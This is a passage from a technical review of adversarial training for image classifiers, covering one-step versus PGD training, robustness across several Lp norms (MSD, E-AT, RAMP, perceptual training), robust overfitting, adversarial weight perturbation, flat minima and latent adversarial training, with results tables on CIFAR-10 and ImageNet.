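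Larger budgets make one-step training harder because the loss can curve more within the allowed perturbation. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report 22.2% accuracy for FGSM-RS and 30.7% for ten-step PGD training, both measured under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts. The gap is 8.4 points, compared with 3.7 under AutoAttack at 8/255 in the SORA experiments. Newer one-step methods do better. As the training and attack budgets rise together from 4/255 to 16/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under ten-step PGD falls from 66.4% to 29.2% and SORA's from 66.9% to 27.1%, with no collapse. *SORA* includes no PGD-trained network in that sweep, so it doesn't give the gap between these methods and PGD training at the larger budgets.

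It does test networks trained at 8/255 against stronger attacks. At an attack budget of 3/255, the PGD-trained network is 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the N-FGSM network and 1.5 points more accurate than the SORA network. At 17/255, it leads both by 2.8 points, which is also a larger gap relative to the remaining accuracy. The two one-step networks have about 14% accuracy at that budget, compared with 17% for the PGD-trained network and 20% for the TRADES network.

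## Can one model be trained against several kinds of perturbation?

PGD training protects a network against the perturbations it trains on, usually those in an L-infinity ball. A perturbation that changes a few pixels a lot, instead of every pixel a little, is outside that ball and often succeeds. Training on several kinds of attack removes most of this weakness but lowers accuracy against attacks in the original norm by a few points. If a network is already robust in one norm, a few epochs of fine-tuning can achieve nearly the same result.

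### Robustness in one norm often fails in another

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image's colour values. The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets an attacker switch twelve values from zero to full brightness. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by that amount, for a total of about 96, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

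Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. PGD training in L-infinity gave 48.1% accuracy in L-infinity but 6.3% in L1. Training in L1 gave 59.5% in L1 and 22.1% in L-infinity. Union accuracy is the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set, so it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under a single attack. Across L1, L2 and L-infinity, it was 6.3% for the L-infinity network and 22.1% for the L1 network.

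Larger networks have the same problem. A WRN-70-16 with 65.6% accuracy against L-infinity perturbations had 8.1% against L1 perturbations. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that their worst accuracy across norms was, on average, 23.5 points below their L-infinity accuracy.

### Why the norms conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed that no classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks on a simple classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues. In this problem, the label is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature usually equals the label, and many others are each weakly correlated with it.

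Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature enough to make the sum average 200 in the wrong direction, but can hardly change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can change the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore fails against L1, and one that relies on the weak features fails against L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

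The conflict is much milder on images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 reached 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained against L1 perturbations of up to about 7.8 reached 66.2% under its own. If the two goals did not conflict, one network could reach a union accuracy, meaning accuracy when either attack may be used on each image, of 66.2%. The best network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks reached 61.1%, while the network trained only in L-infinity reached 16.4%. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) expresses such shortfalls as a competitiveness ratio, which is a model's accuracy divided by the best achievable. If 66.2% is the best achievable, the ratio here is 92%.

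The networks trained on both attacks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so they had enough capacity to fit both. The shortfall therefore came from poor generalisation to new images.

### Training on the worst attack or the average

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for a list of perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attack gives the highest loss on each image:

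$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_i \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \frac1n \sum_i \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Suppose the three attacks give losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 2.0 on an image. A weight update that changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 2.3 lowers the average loss but raises the maximum, which is the loss that matters if the attacker can choose the norm. Max training suits a defender facing such an attacker. Max training and average training both need a separate search for each norm, so with three norms and ten steps per search they take over 30 passes per batch, compared with 11 for PGD training.

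On handwritten digits, training against L1, L2 and L-infinity together led to gradient masking. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network learned first-layer units that ignore any pixel below a threshold. An L-infinity attacker can't push a black pixel past the threshold, but an L1 or L2 attacker can. PGD doesn't find these L1 and L2 attacks because the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold. Gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%.

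### Choosing the norm at every step

The max strategy runs each search to the end before comparing the results. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) introduces multi steepest descent (MSD), which instead compares the norms at every step of a single search.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Form one candidate step per norm. The L-infinity and L2 steps are the same as in PGD, and the L1 step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.
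3. Add each candidate step to the current perturbation and project the result into the ball for that norm.
4. Compute the loss for each result, keep the highest, and repeat.

The search can start with a change to a few pixels and later switch to a faint change across the whole image, but the final perturbation always lies in one of the three balls. Each step uses three forward passes but only one backward pass, so MSD takes about twice as long as PGD training.

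Maini and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 with gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg, 34.9% for max and 15.6% for PGD training in L-infinity. On handwritten digits, MSD reached 58.4% and max 42.1%. Max was also hard to tune on the digits, where only a tenth of the settings tried gave more than 40%.

In Croce and Hein's later comparison, MSD no longer led on CIFAR-10. It reached 43.9% and max reached 44.0%, so MSD's remaining advantage is that it takes less time.

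### Training only on the extreme norms

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), leaves out the L2 attack. Their reasoning is based on linear classifiers, which have a flat decision boundary. If a flat boundary does not cross the L1 ball or the L-infinity ball, it also does not cross their convex hull, which includes every point on a line between the two balls. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the hull contains an L2 ball of radius 0.61, while the union of the two balls contains one of radius only 0.22. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists the L1 and L-infinity attacks also resists the L2 attack. Deep networks trained with E-AT resisted L2 attacks too, even though they are not linear.

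E-AT runs one attack per batch, which keeps its cost close to that of PGD training. It picks the L1 attack with probability

$$\frac{e_1}{e_1 + e_\infty}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_\infty$ are running averages of the training error under each attack. If a network trained in L-infinity starts with errors of 92% in L1 and 52% in L-infinity, about 64% of the batches use L1.

Three epochs of E-AT, which took about eight minutes, raised the L1 accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 48.7%. Its L-infinity accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%, and its union accuracy rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. For the WRN-70-16, union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, but L-infinity accuracy fell by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 0% to 21.7%.

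### Reducing the conflict between norms

Fine-tuning a network on L1 attacks quickly erodes its L-infinity robustness. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, add a penalty to slow this loss. They first choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which at the usual budgets are L-infinity and L1. With $x_\infty$ and $x_1$ for the same image attacked in each norm, RAMP minimises

$$L_{\max} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_\infty) \,\|\, p(x_1)\big)$$

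where $L_{\max}$ is the larger of the two cross-entropies. The KL term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack, so it never pulls the L1 prediction towards a wrong answer.

RAMP also includes a step to recover clean accuracy. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, starting from the same weights. For each layer, it then computes the cosine similarity between the two copies' weight changes. If the similarity is positive, RAMP multiplies the clean change by it. Otherwise, it discards the clean change. It then adds half of what remains of the clean change and half of the adversarial change to the starting weights. When Jiang and Singh added this step to ordinary L-infinity training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.4% to 48.3%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

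The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. SAT (stochastic adversarial training) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. The times come from Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs on the same architecture.

| Training method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD in L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
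| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | between E-AT and max |

Every method that trains on several norms gains at least 33 points of union accuracy over PGD training and loses 2 to 7 points of L-infinity accuracy. The methods differ much less from one another. RAMP leads max by 0.6 points, about one standard deviation.

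RAMP's advantage over E-AT is larger when the network being fine-tuned is big. On a WRN-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra images, its union accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 47.9% for E-AT. On an ImageNet transformer, the figures were 29.1% and 23.4%, although RAMP's clean and L-infinity accuracies were both 2.4 points lower than E-AT's. Croce and Hein had measured a union accuracy of 26.7% for E-AT on the same transformer, so part of the gap in union accuracy may come from differences in training or testing.

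E-AT's performance also depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max and 37.1% for RAMP. This budget is far above the 0.61 that the convex hull covers, so Croce and Hein's argument for leaving out L2 attacks does not apply.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A list of norms still leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Shifting an image by one pixel, for example, can change many colour values a lot. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore limit how different the perturbed image looks, as estimated by a neural network. They use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the network's internal activations on two images. At each position in each layer, LPIPS rescales the activations to length 1. It then adjusts for layer size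 and joins all the results into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) still perturbs pixels, unlike latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden activations directly. Its attack maximises

$$\max_{k \neq y}\big[z_k(x') - z_y(x')\big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the image stays within the limit and grows once the image exceeds it. During training, PAT uses a faster version that doesn't search for the best $\lambda$ and skips the final projection, so some training images exceed the limit slightly. The features can come from the network being trained or from a separate one, such as AlexNet, an older image classifier.

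To check that LPIPS matches human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked images for one second each. Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks. The union covers L-infinity and L2 attacks, a spatial attack that bends the image, and an attack that changes its colours. For ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it also includes an attack on JPEG-compressed images. PAT's training used none of these attacks. The last column gives accuracy under the full version of PAT's own attack.

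| Dataset | Training method | Clean | L-infinity | Spatial | Union | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD in L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max over the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
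| ImageNet-100 | PGD in L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | PGD in L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, PAT with its own features matched max training in a quarter of the time, without training on any of the test attacks. But its L-infinity accuracy was 19 points lower than that of PGD training, a much larger drop than with the methods for several norms. It also had almost no robustness to the perceptual attack, the kind it was trained to resist, despite its success against the other attacks.

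These attacks were new to PAT, but most of their perturbations fall within its perceptual limit. Croce and Hein tried more visible changes, including patches, altered borders, fog and snow. Union accuracy over eight such attacks was 8.0% for PAT, 15.9% for E-AT and 2.0% for PGD training in L-infinity, though the PAT network had a different architecture. LPIPS can also be fooled, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out, so a small LPIPS distance doesn't guarantee that two images look alike.

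### Newer results

Recent work often starts from a robust network and adds attacks later. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, max training from scratch reached 40.8% union accuracy over L-infinity and spatial attacks. Ten epochs of max fine-tuning on a network already trained against L-infinity attacks reached 41.6% in a sixth of the time, or about half the time if the original training is included. Adding a regularisation term to that original training raised accuracy on the unseen spatial attack from 14.9% to 34.8%, with no change in L-infinity accuracy and a 2.8-point drop in clean accuracy.

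*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on weight statistics and reports higher union accuracy at two sets of budgets. For certified robustness, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) adapts the max and random strategies and reports union gains of up to 25.8% on CIFAR-10 over an earlier certified method. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the improvement of redesigned losses such as TRADES and MART over standard adversarial training as marginal when a model faces diverse threats.

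*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses different weights for different inputs, so that one set doesn't have to handle every norm. Zhang and Wang train one network in L1 and another in L-infinity, then use MSD to train a curved path of robust networks between their weights. Networks along this path have different strengths, so they take four versions of the three layers that matter most for robustness, choosing those that do best on clean images and in each of the three norms. A small router picks one version for each input. An attacker could try to steer an image to the version least able to handle it, so they only use points on the path whose worst accuracy across the norms is within two percentage points of the best.

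On CIFAR-100, the combined network's union accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. It beat the best single network from such a path by 2.4 points. It has more weights than the networks it beat, which may explain part of the gain. Training takes 150 epochs for each of the two starting networks and another 100 for the path and the final fine-tuning. The combined network's L-infinity accuracy was 19.7%, about nine points below what Yang and colleagues measured for a somewhat larger network trained with PGD in that norm alone.

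## Why does robustness fall late in training, and does perturbing the weights help?

Training length can matter as much as the choice of loss. When PGD training on CIFAR-10 runs for its full schedule, the network's robust accuracy ends about eight points below its peak, a decline researchers call robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it takes many epochs and also happens with multi-step attacks. Stopping early avoids it and needs no extra computation. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs, also prevents most of the decline. It raises peak accuracy under AutoAttack by one to three points and adds about 8% to the training time.

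### The decline after the learning rate drops

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy under ten-step PGD. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. In ordinary training, test accuracy rarely falls this way, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

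The same decline appeared on all four datasets they tried. The best figure is the highest robust test accuracy at any checkpoint, and the final one is an average over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | Norm | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | L-infinity | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| House numbers | L2 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
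| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | L2 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had published. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves but lowered peak robustness and did not prevent the later decline. Wider networks were more robust, but their robustness also declined. The perturbation budget matters more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a much milder decline at 2/255 than at 8/255.

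The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting aside some training images and keeping the checkpoint that is most robust on them. With 1,000 such images, a small residual network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, 0.2 points below its best checkpoint on the test set. Penalties on large weights, erasing patches of images and blending pairs of images all did worse, with final accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2%. Early stopping combined with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images reached 59.8%, and was the only method that clearly beat early stopping alone.

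### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

Rice and colleagues also found that early stopping erased the published advantage of TRADES over PGD training. Under the same PGD-20 attack, their best PGD-trained checkpoint had 57.7% accuracy, and the reported figure for TRADES was 56.6%. When they ran the TRADES code for a full schedule, its accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end.

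TRADES had therefore benefited from early stopping itself. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES code stops training one epoch after the learning rate drops. They also note that the PGD training of Rice and colleagues beat the original result of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping, so other settings must have contributed. The TRADES code and the code of Rice and colleagues differ in the penalty on large weights, the random start of the attack, and whether batch normalisation, which rescales activations, runs in training or test mode during the attack. Together, such differences can change robust accuracy by about 5 points, which is more than most new losses improve it.

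### Memorising random labels

One explanation for the decline is that the network starts to memorise training images that it can't learn in a useful way. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but PGD training failed to converge. Changing the architecture, optimiser, number of attack steps or perturbation budget did not help.

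TRADES succeeded with the same architecture, so the network had enough capacity. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean cross-entropy term in TRADES, which lets the network memorise the clean images first. In the first 25 epochs, clean training accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not. PGD training has no clean term, and its gradient can change abruptly between weight updates.

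To see why, let $J(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one image $x$. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the weight gradient of the ordinary loss $L$ by at most $Kd$. Then for two sets of weights,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1, x) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2, x)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

The last term appears because a tiny weight change can move the attack to a different point in the ball. Both attacked points lie within $\epsilon$ of the clean image, so each adds at most $\epsilon K$. The last term remains even when the two sets of weights are almost equal and the first term on the right is close to zero.

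The bound allows large jumps but doesn't prove that they happen in real networks. When Dong and colleagues moved the initial weights slightly in a random direction, the PGD gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed more smoothly. They then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked cross-entropy, gradually raising the attacked share from 0 to 1. Training then converged even though the labels were random, which is good evidence that PGD training fails because of how it starts.

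The random-label experiment shows that networks can memorise attacked images, but not that memorisation causes robust overfitting on real labels. Dong and colleagues argue separately that it does. Some images lie close to the decision boundary, so a sensible classifier would have low confidence on their attacked copies. The training labels still assign full probability to one class, and late in training the network learns to fit them.

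Two observations fit this account. The decline disappears at small budgets, where full confidence is more reasonable. The difficulty ranking of the training images was also nearly the same for two networks trained from different random seeds (rank correlation 0.85), so the difficulty seems to come from the images. Neither observation shows that memorising the hard images causes the decline.

Their remedy gives more direct support. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises the squared distance between that average and the network's prediction on the attacked image. On a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.8% to 49.6% at the end of training, and from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best checkpoint. Label smoothing, which treats every image alike, ended at 44.4%. Using a different target for each image seems to help more than lowering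 confidence on all of them.

The cause is still disputed. Robey and colleagues, for example, blame attacks that maximise cross-entropy instead of the logit gap, and many researchers think the training sets are too small.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) shifted a network's weights in random directions, generated new adversarial images at each point and plotted the loss. Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103 of 200, shifting the weights barely changed the loss. After that, shifting them in either direction raised the loss more steeply as the gap between training and test robustness widened. By the end, the network had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images.

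AWP flattens this surface by adding a second adversary, which perturbs the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac1n \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta + v,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each image has its own input perturbation $\delta_i$, but all images share the weight perturbation $v$. The limit on $v$ is relative to the size of each layer's weights because their absolute size can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged.

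One round of training goes as follows.

1. Run PGD on the inputs with the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights. Move each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, and project the change back to the limit if it is too large.
3. At the perturbed weights, compute the gradient of the loss on the same attacked inputs.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with that gradient.

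For example, if a layer's weights have norm 2 and $\gamma = 0.005$, the perturbation can have length up to 0.01. If two minima have the same loss but second derivatives of 100 and 10,000 along the worst direction, the perturbation raises the loss by $\frac12 \times 100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$ at the first and by 0.5 at the second. The PGD training objective is the same at both minima, but the AWP objective is much lower at the first.

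Ten-step PGD training needs 11 forward-backward passes. AWP adds one more, which is consistent with the 8% extra time that Wu and colleagues report. In ordinary training, the extra pass doubles the computation, according to *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024).

Wu and colleagues added AWP to several methods on CIFAR-10, using wide residual networks. The figures come from the best checkpoints:

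| Method | Clean accuracy, without → with AWP | AutoAttack, without → with AWP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.07% → 85.57% | 52.60% → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 53.08% → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 51.10% → 54.23% |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% → 88.25% | 59.53% → 60.05% |

The gains of 3.1 points for TRADES and MART are larger than those of most alternative losses in the earlier sections, and clean accuracy also rises slightly. AWP helps much more at the last checkpoint than at the best one. On a smaller network, it raised the PGD-20 accuracy of a PGD-trained model from 44.4% to 54.7% at the last checkpoint, but only from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best.

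Perturbation sizes $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005 improved robustness, but at 0.02 the network had trouble fitting even the training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that worst-case weight perturbations can undermine robustness and proposes a rule for limiting them. Random perturbations are a poor substitute for worst-case ones because they flatten the loss only when they are large enough to disrupt training.

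AWP also doesn't eliminate gradient masking in TRADES. Li and colleagues found that all ten of their CIFAR-100 runs with AWP at $\beta = 3$ were unstable, averaging 31.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 16.2% under AutoAttack. They suspect that AWP flattens the surface overall but leaves small rugged areas that mislead the attack.

### Do flat minima explain robustness?

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness numerically instead of judging it from plots. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in robust loss when each layer's weights move in a random direction by up to half their norm. Their worst-case measure is the largest rise an attack can find within a much smaller limit, 0.075% of the norm. On both measures, smaller values mean a flatter loss.

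The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. SiLU is a smooth activation function, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss landscape.

| Method | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack, early stopping | Average rise in loss | Worst rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
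| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all of Stutz and colleagues' models, the average-case measure correlated with robust test loss at 0.85. The worst-case measure, which is closer to what AWP minimises, correlated at 0.54, although they caution that it depends more on the chosen limit. Both measures rose as soon as robust overfitting began.

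Flatter minima were not always more robust, though. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum in the table by the average measure, but it was less robust than TRADES, AWP or AutoAugment. SiLU improved robustness even though it made the loss less flat than plain PGD training did. Early stopping also removes most of the differences in robustness between methods. It shrinks AWP's lead over PGD training from 8.5 points to 1.0, or ten images out of 1,000.

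Part of the correlation between flatness and robustness may come from confidence. A network that makes wrong predictions with high confidence has a high robust loss, and small weight changes can then move that loss a lot. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) fits this idea, since its method only softens the training labels and still produces a flatter loss. AWP is better evidence that flatness itself improves robustness, because it acts on flatness directly. But it also makes the training set harder to fit, so flatness may not be the only reason it works. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, robust accuracy on training images was 57% with AWP and 89% without it.

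Theoretical work also limits what flatness can explain. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness implies robustness only close to an input. Farther away, they often found adversarial examples in large flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, also found an error in their local guarantee. The guarantee relies on the loss gradient being zero for every training example at a minimum of the training loss, but only the average gradient has to be zero there. In Opazo's counterexample, three identical inputs have two different labels between them, so their gradients average to zero even though the individual gradients are not zero. A small change to the input then raises the loss by more than 210 times the guaranteed limit. These results concern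 the curvature of the last layer, so they count against flatness as a general guarantee of robustness but not against AWP's measured gains.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) instead links the gap between training and test robustness to how the loss changes with the input. Adversarial training flattens the loss around the training images, but the loss can remain steep around new ones. If this explanation is right, more training images should help directly.

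### AWP and large synthetic datasets

Large synthetic datasets remove the late decline in robustness that AWP was designed to prevent. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used TRADES with weight averaging but without AWP. Without generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.4% at the best checkpoint to 45.3% at the last, but with 500,000 generated images it was 62.8% at both.

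AWP could still raise the peak, but probably not by much. When Wu and colleagues added it to robust self-training with 500,000 extra real images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

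## What changes when the attack is applied to hidden features instead of pixels?

Latent adversarial training changes a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, whereas adversarial weight perturbation changes its weights during training. Searching over activations can take less computation than searching over pixels and may expose failures that a pixel search misses. But hidden features have no natural unit of size, and some perturbed features match no possible image. Other methods still perturb pixels but choose the perturbation by its effect on the features.

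Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, latent fine-tuning scored five points higher than the original PGD-trained model, while feature scattering, which perturbs pixels to move features, scored seven points lower.

### The latent objective

Split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into the activations of some hidden layer, and a head $g$, which turns those activations into logits. PGD training solves

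$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \right]$$

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the pixels to the features:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

The search is still projected gradient ascent, but each step runs only the head (the layers after the attacked features), so attacking a later layer takes less computation per step. The weight update still trains both the head and the layers before it.

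A latent attack can produce features that no image could. Suppose the input is a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, the features are $(x, 1-x)$, and the head adds them and subtracts 0.9. Every input gets a score of 0.1, so no change to the pixel can flip the prediction. A latent attack that lowers each feature by 0.1 brings the score to $-0.1$ and flips it. Training against this attack would correct an error that no pixel value can cause.

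In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) see these unreachable states as a possible advantage. Developers never find every input that makes a model fail, but a latent attack might trigger the same internal computation as an input they missed. This is a hypothesis about how networks represent concepts, and it doesn't follow from the objective.

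### Setting a limit on the perturbation

A fixed limit isn't enough, because the network can escape it by making its activations larger, as Goodfellow and colleagues found.

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) measure how far pixel attacks move the features at the chosen layer and set the limit $\epsilon$ in proportion to the average, so it grows if the features get larger. Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest clean activation in the batch. They also tried scaling the perturbation by each feature's standard deviation, since some features may vary much more than others, but found no clear difference in results. The choice of norm also seems to matter little, since Kumari and colleagues got almost the same robust accuracy with an L2 limit as with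 an L-infinity one.

### Layer-wise training with stored gradients

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method that perturbs many layers at once with no extra passes. The method stores the sign of the loss gradient at each chosen layer during the backward pass. On the next batch, it multiplies the stored signs by a step size and adds them to the new activations. Each image therefore gets a perturbation computed for another image, usually of a different class.

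On a small CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial training, these borrowed perturbations still lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7% when applied to all layers at size 0.1. FGSM on the pixels at the same nominal size lowered it to 41.6%. The borrowed gradients had almost no effect when applied to the pixels alone.

The main goal was higher clean accuracy. A 56-layer residual network improved from 91.5% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100. AlexNet, an older network, improved from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet.

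Layer-wise training, which attacks hidden features, improved robustness less than training on pixel attacks. Under an FGSM attack of size 0.1, accuracy was 34.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with layer-wise training and 77.1% with training on FGSM images. The tests included no multi-step attack, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

An analysis of a small network suggests why the two kinds of training differ. FGSM training reduced sensitivity to changes in every direction, while layer-wise training mostly reduced it in directions where it was already low. Layer-wise training may therefore have kept more of the variation that helps classify clean images.

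### Fine-tuning a robust network

PGD training leaves the hidden layers vulnerable to attack. Kumari and colleagues attacked the hidden features of a PGD-trained network at several depths, with the perturbation limit set as above, and the later parts of the network were less robust than the whole network. This is possible because the early layers can shrink a pixel perturbation before it reaches fragile later layers.

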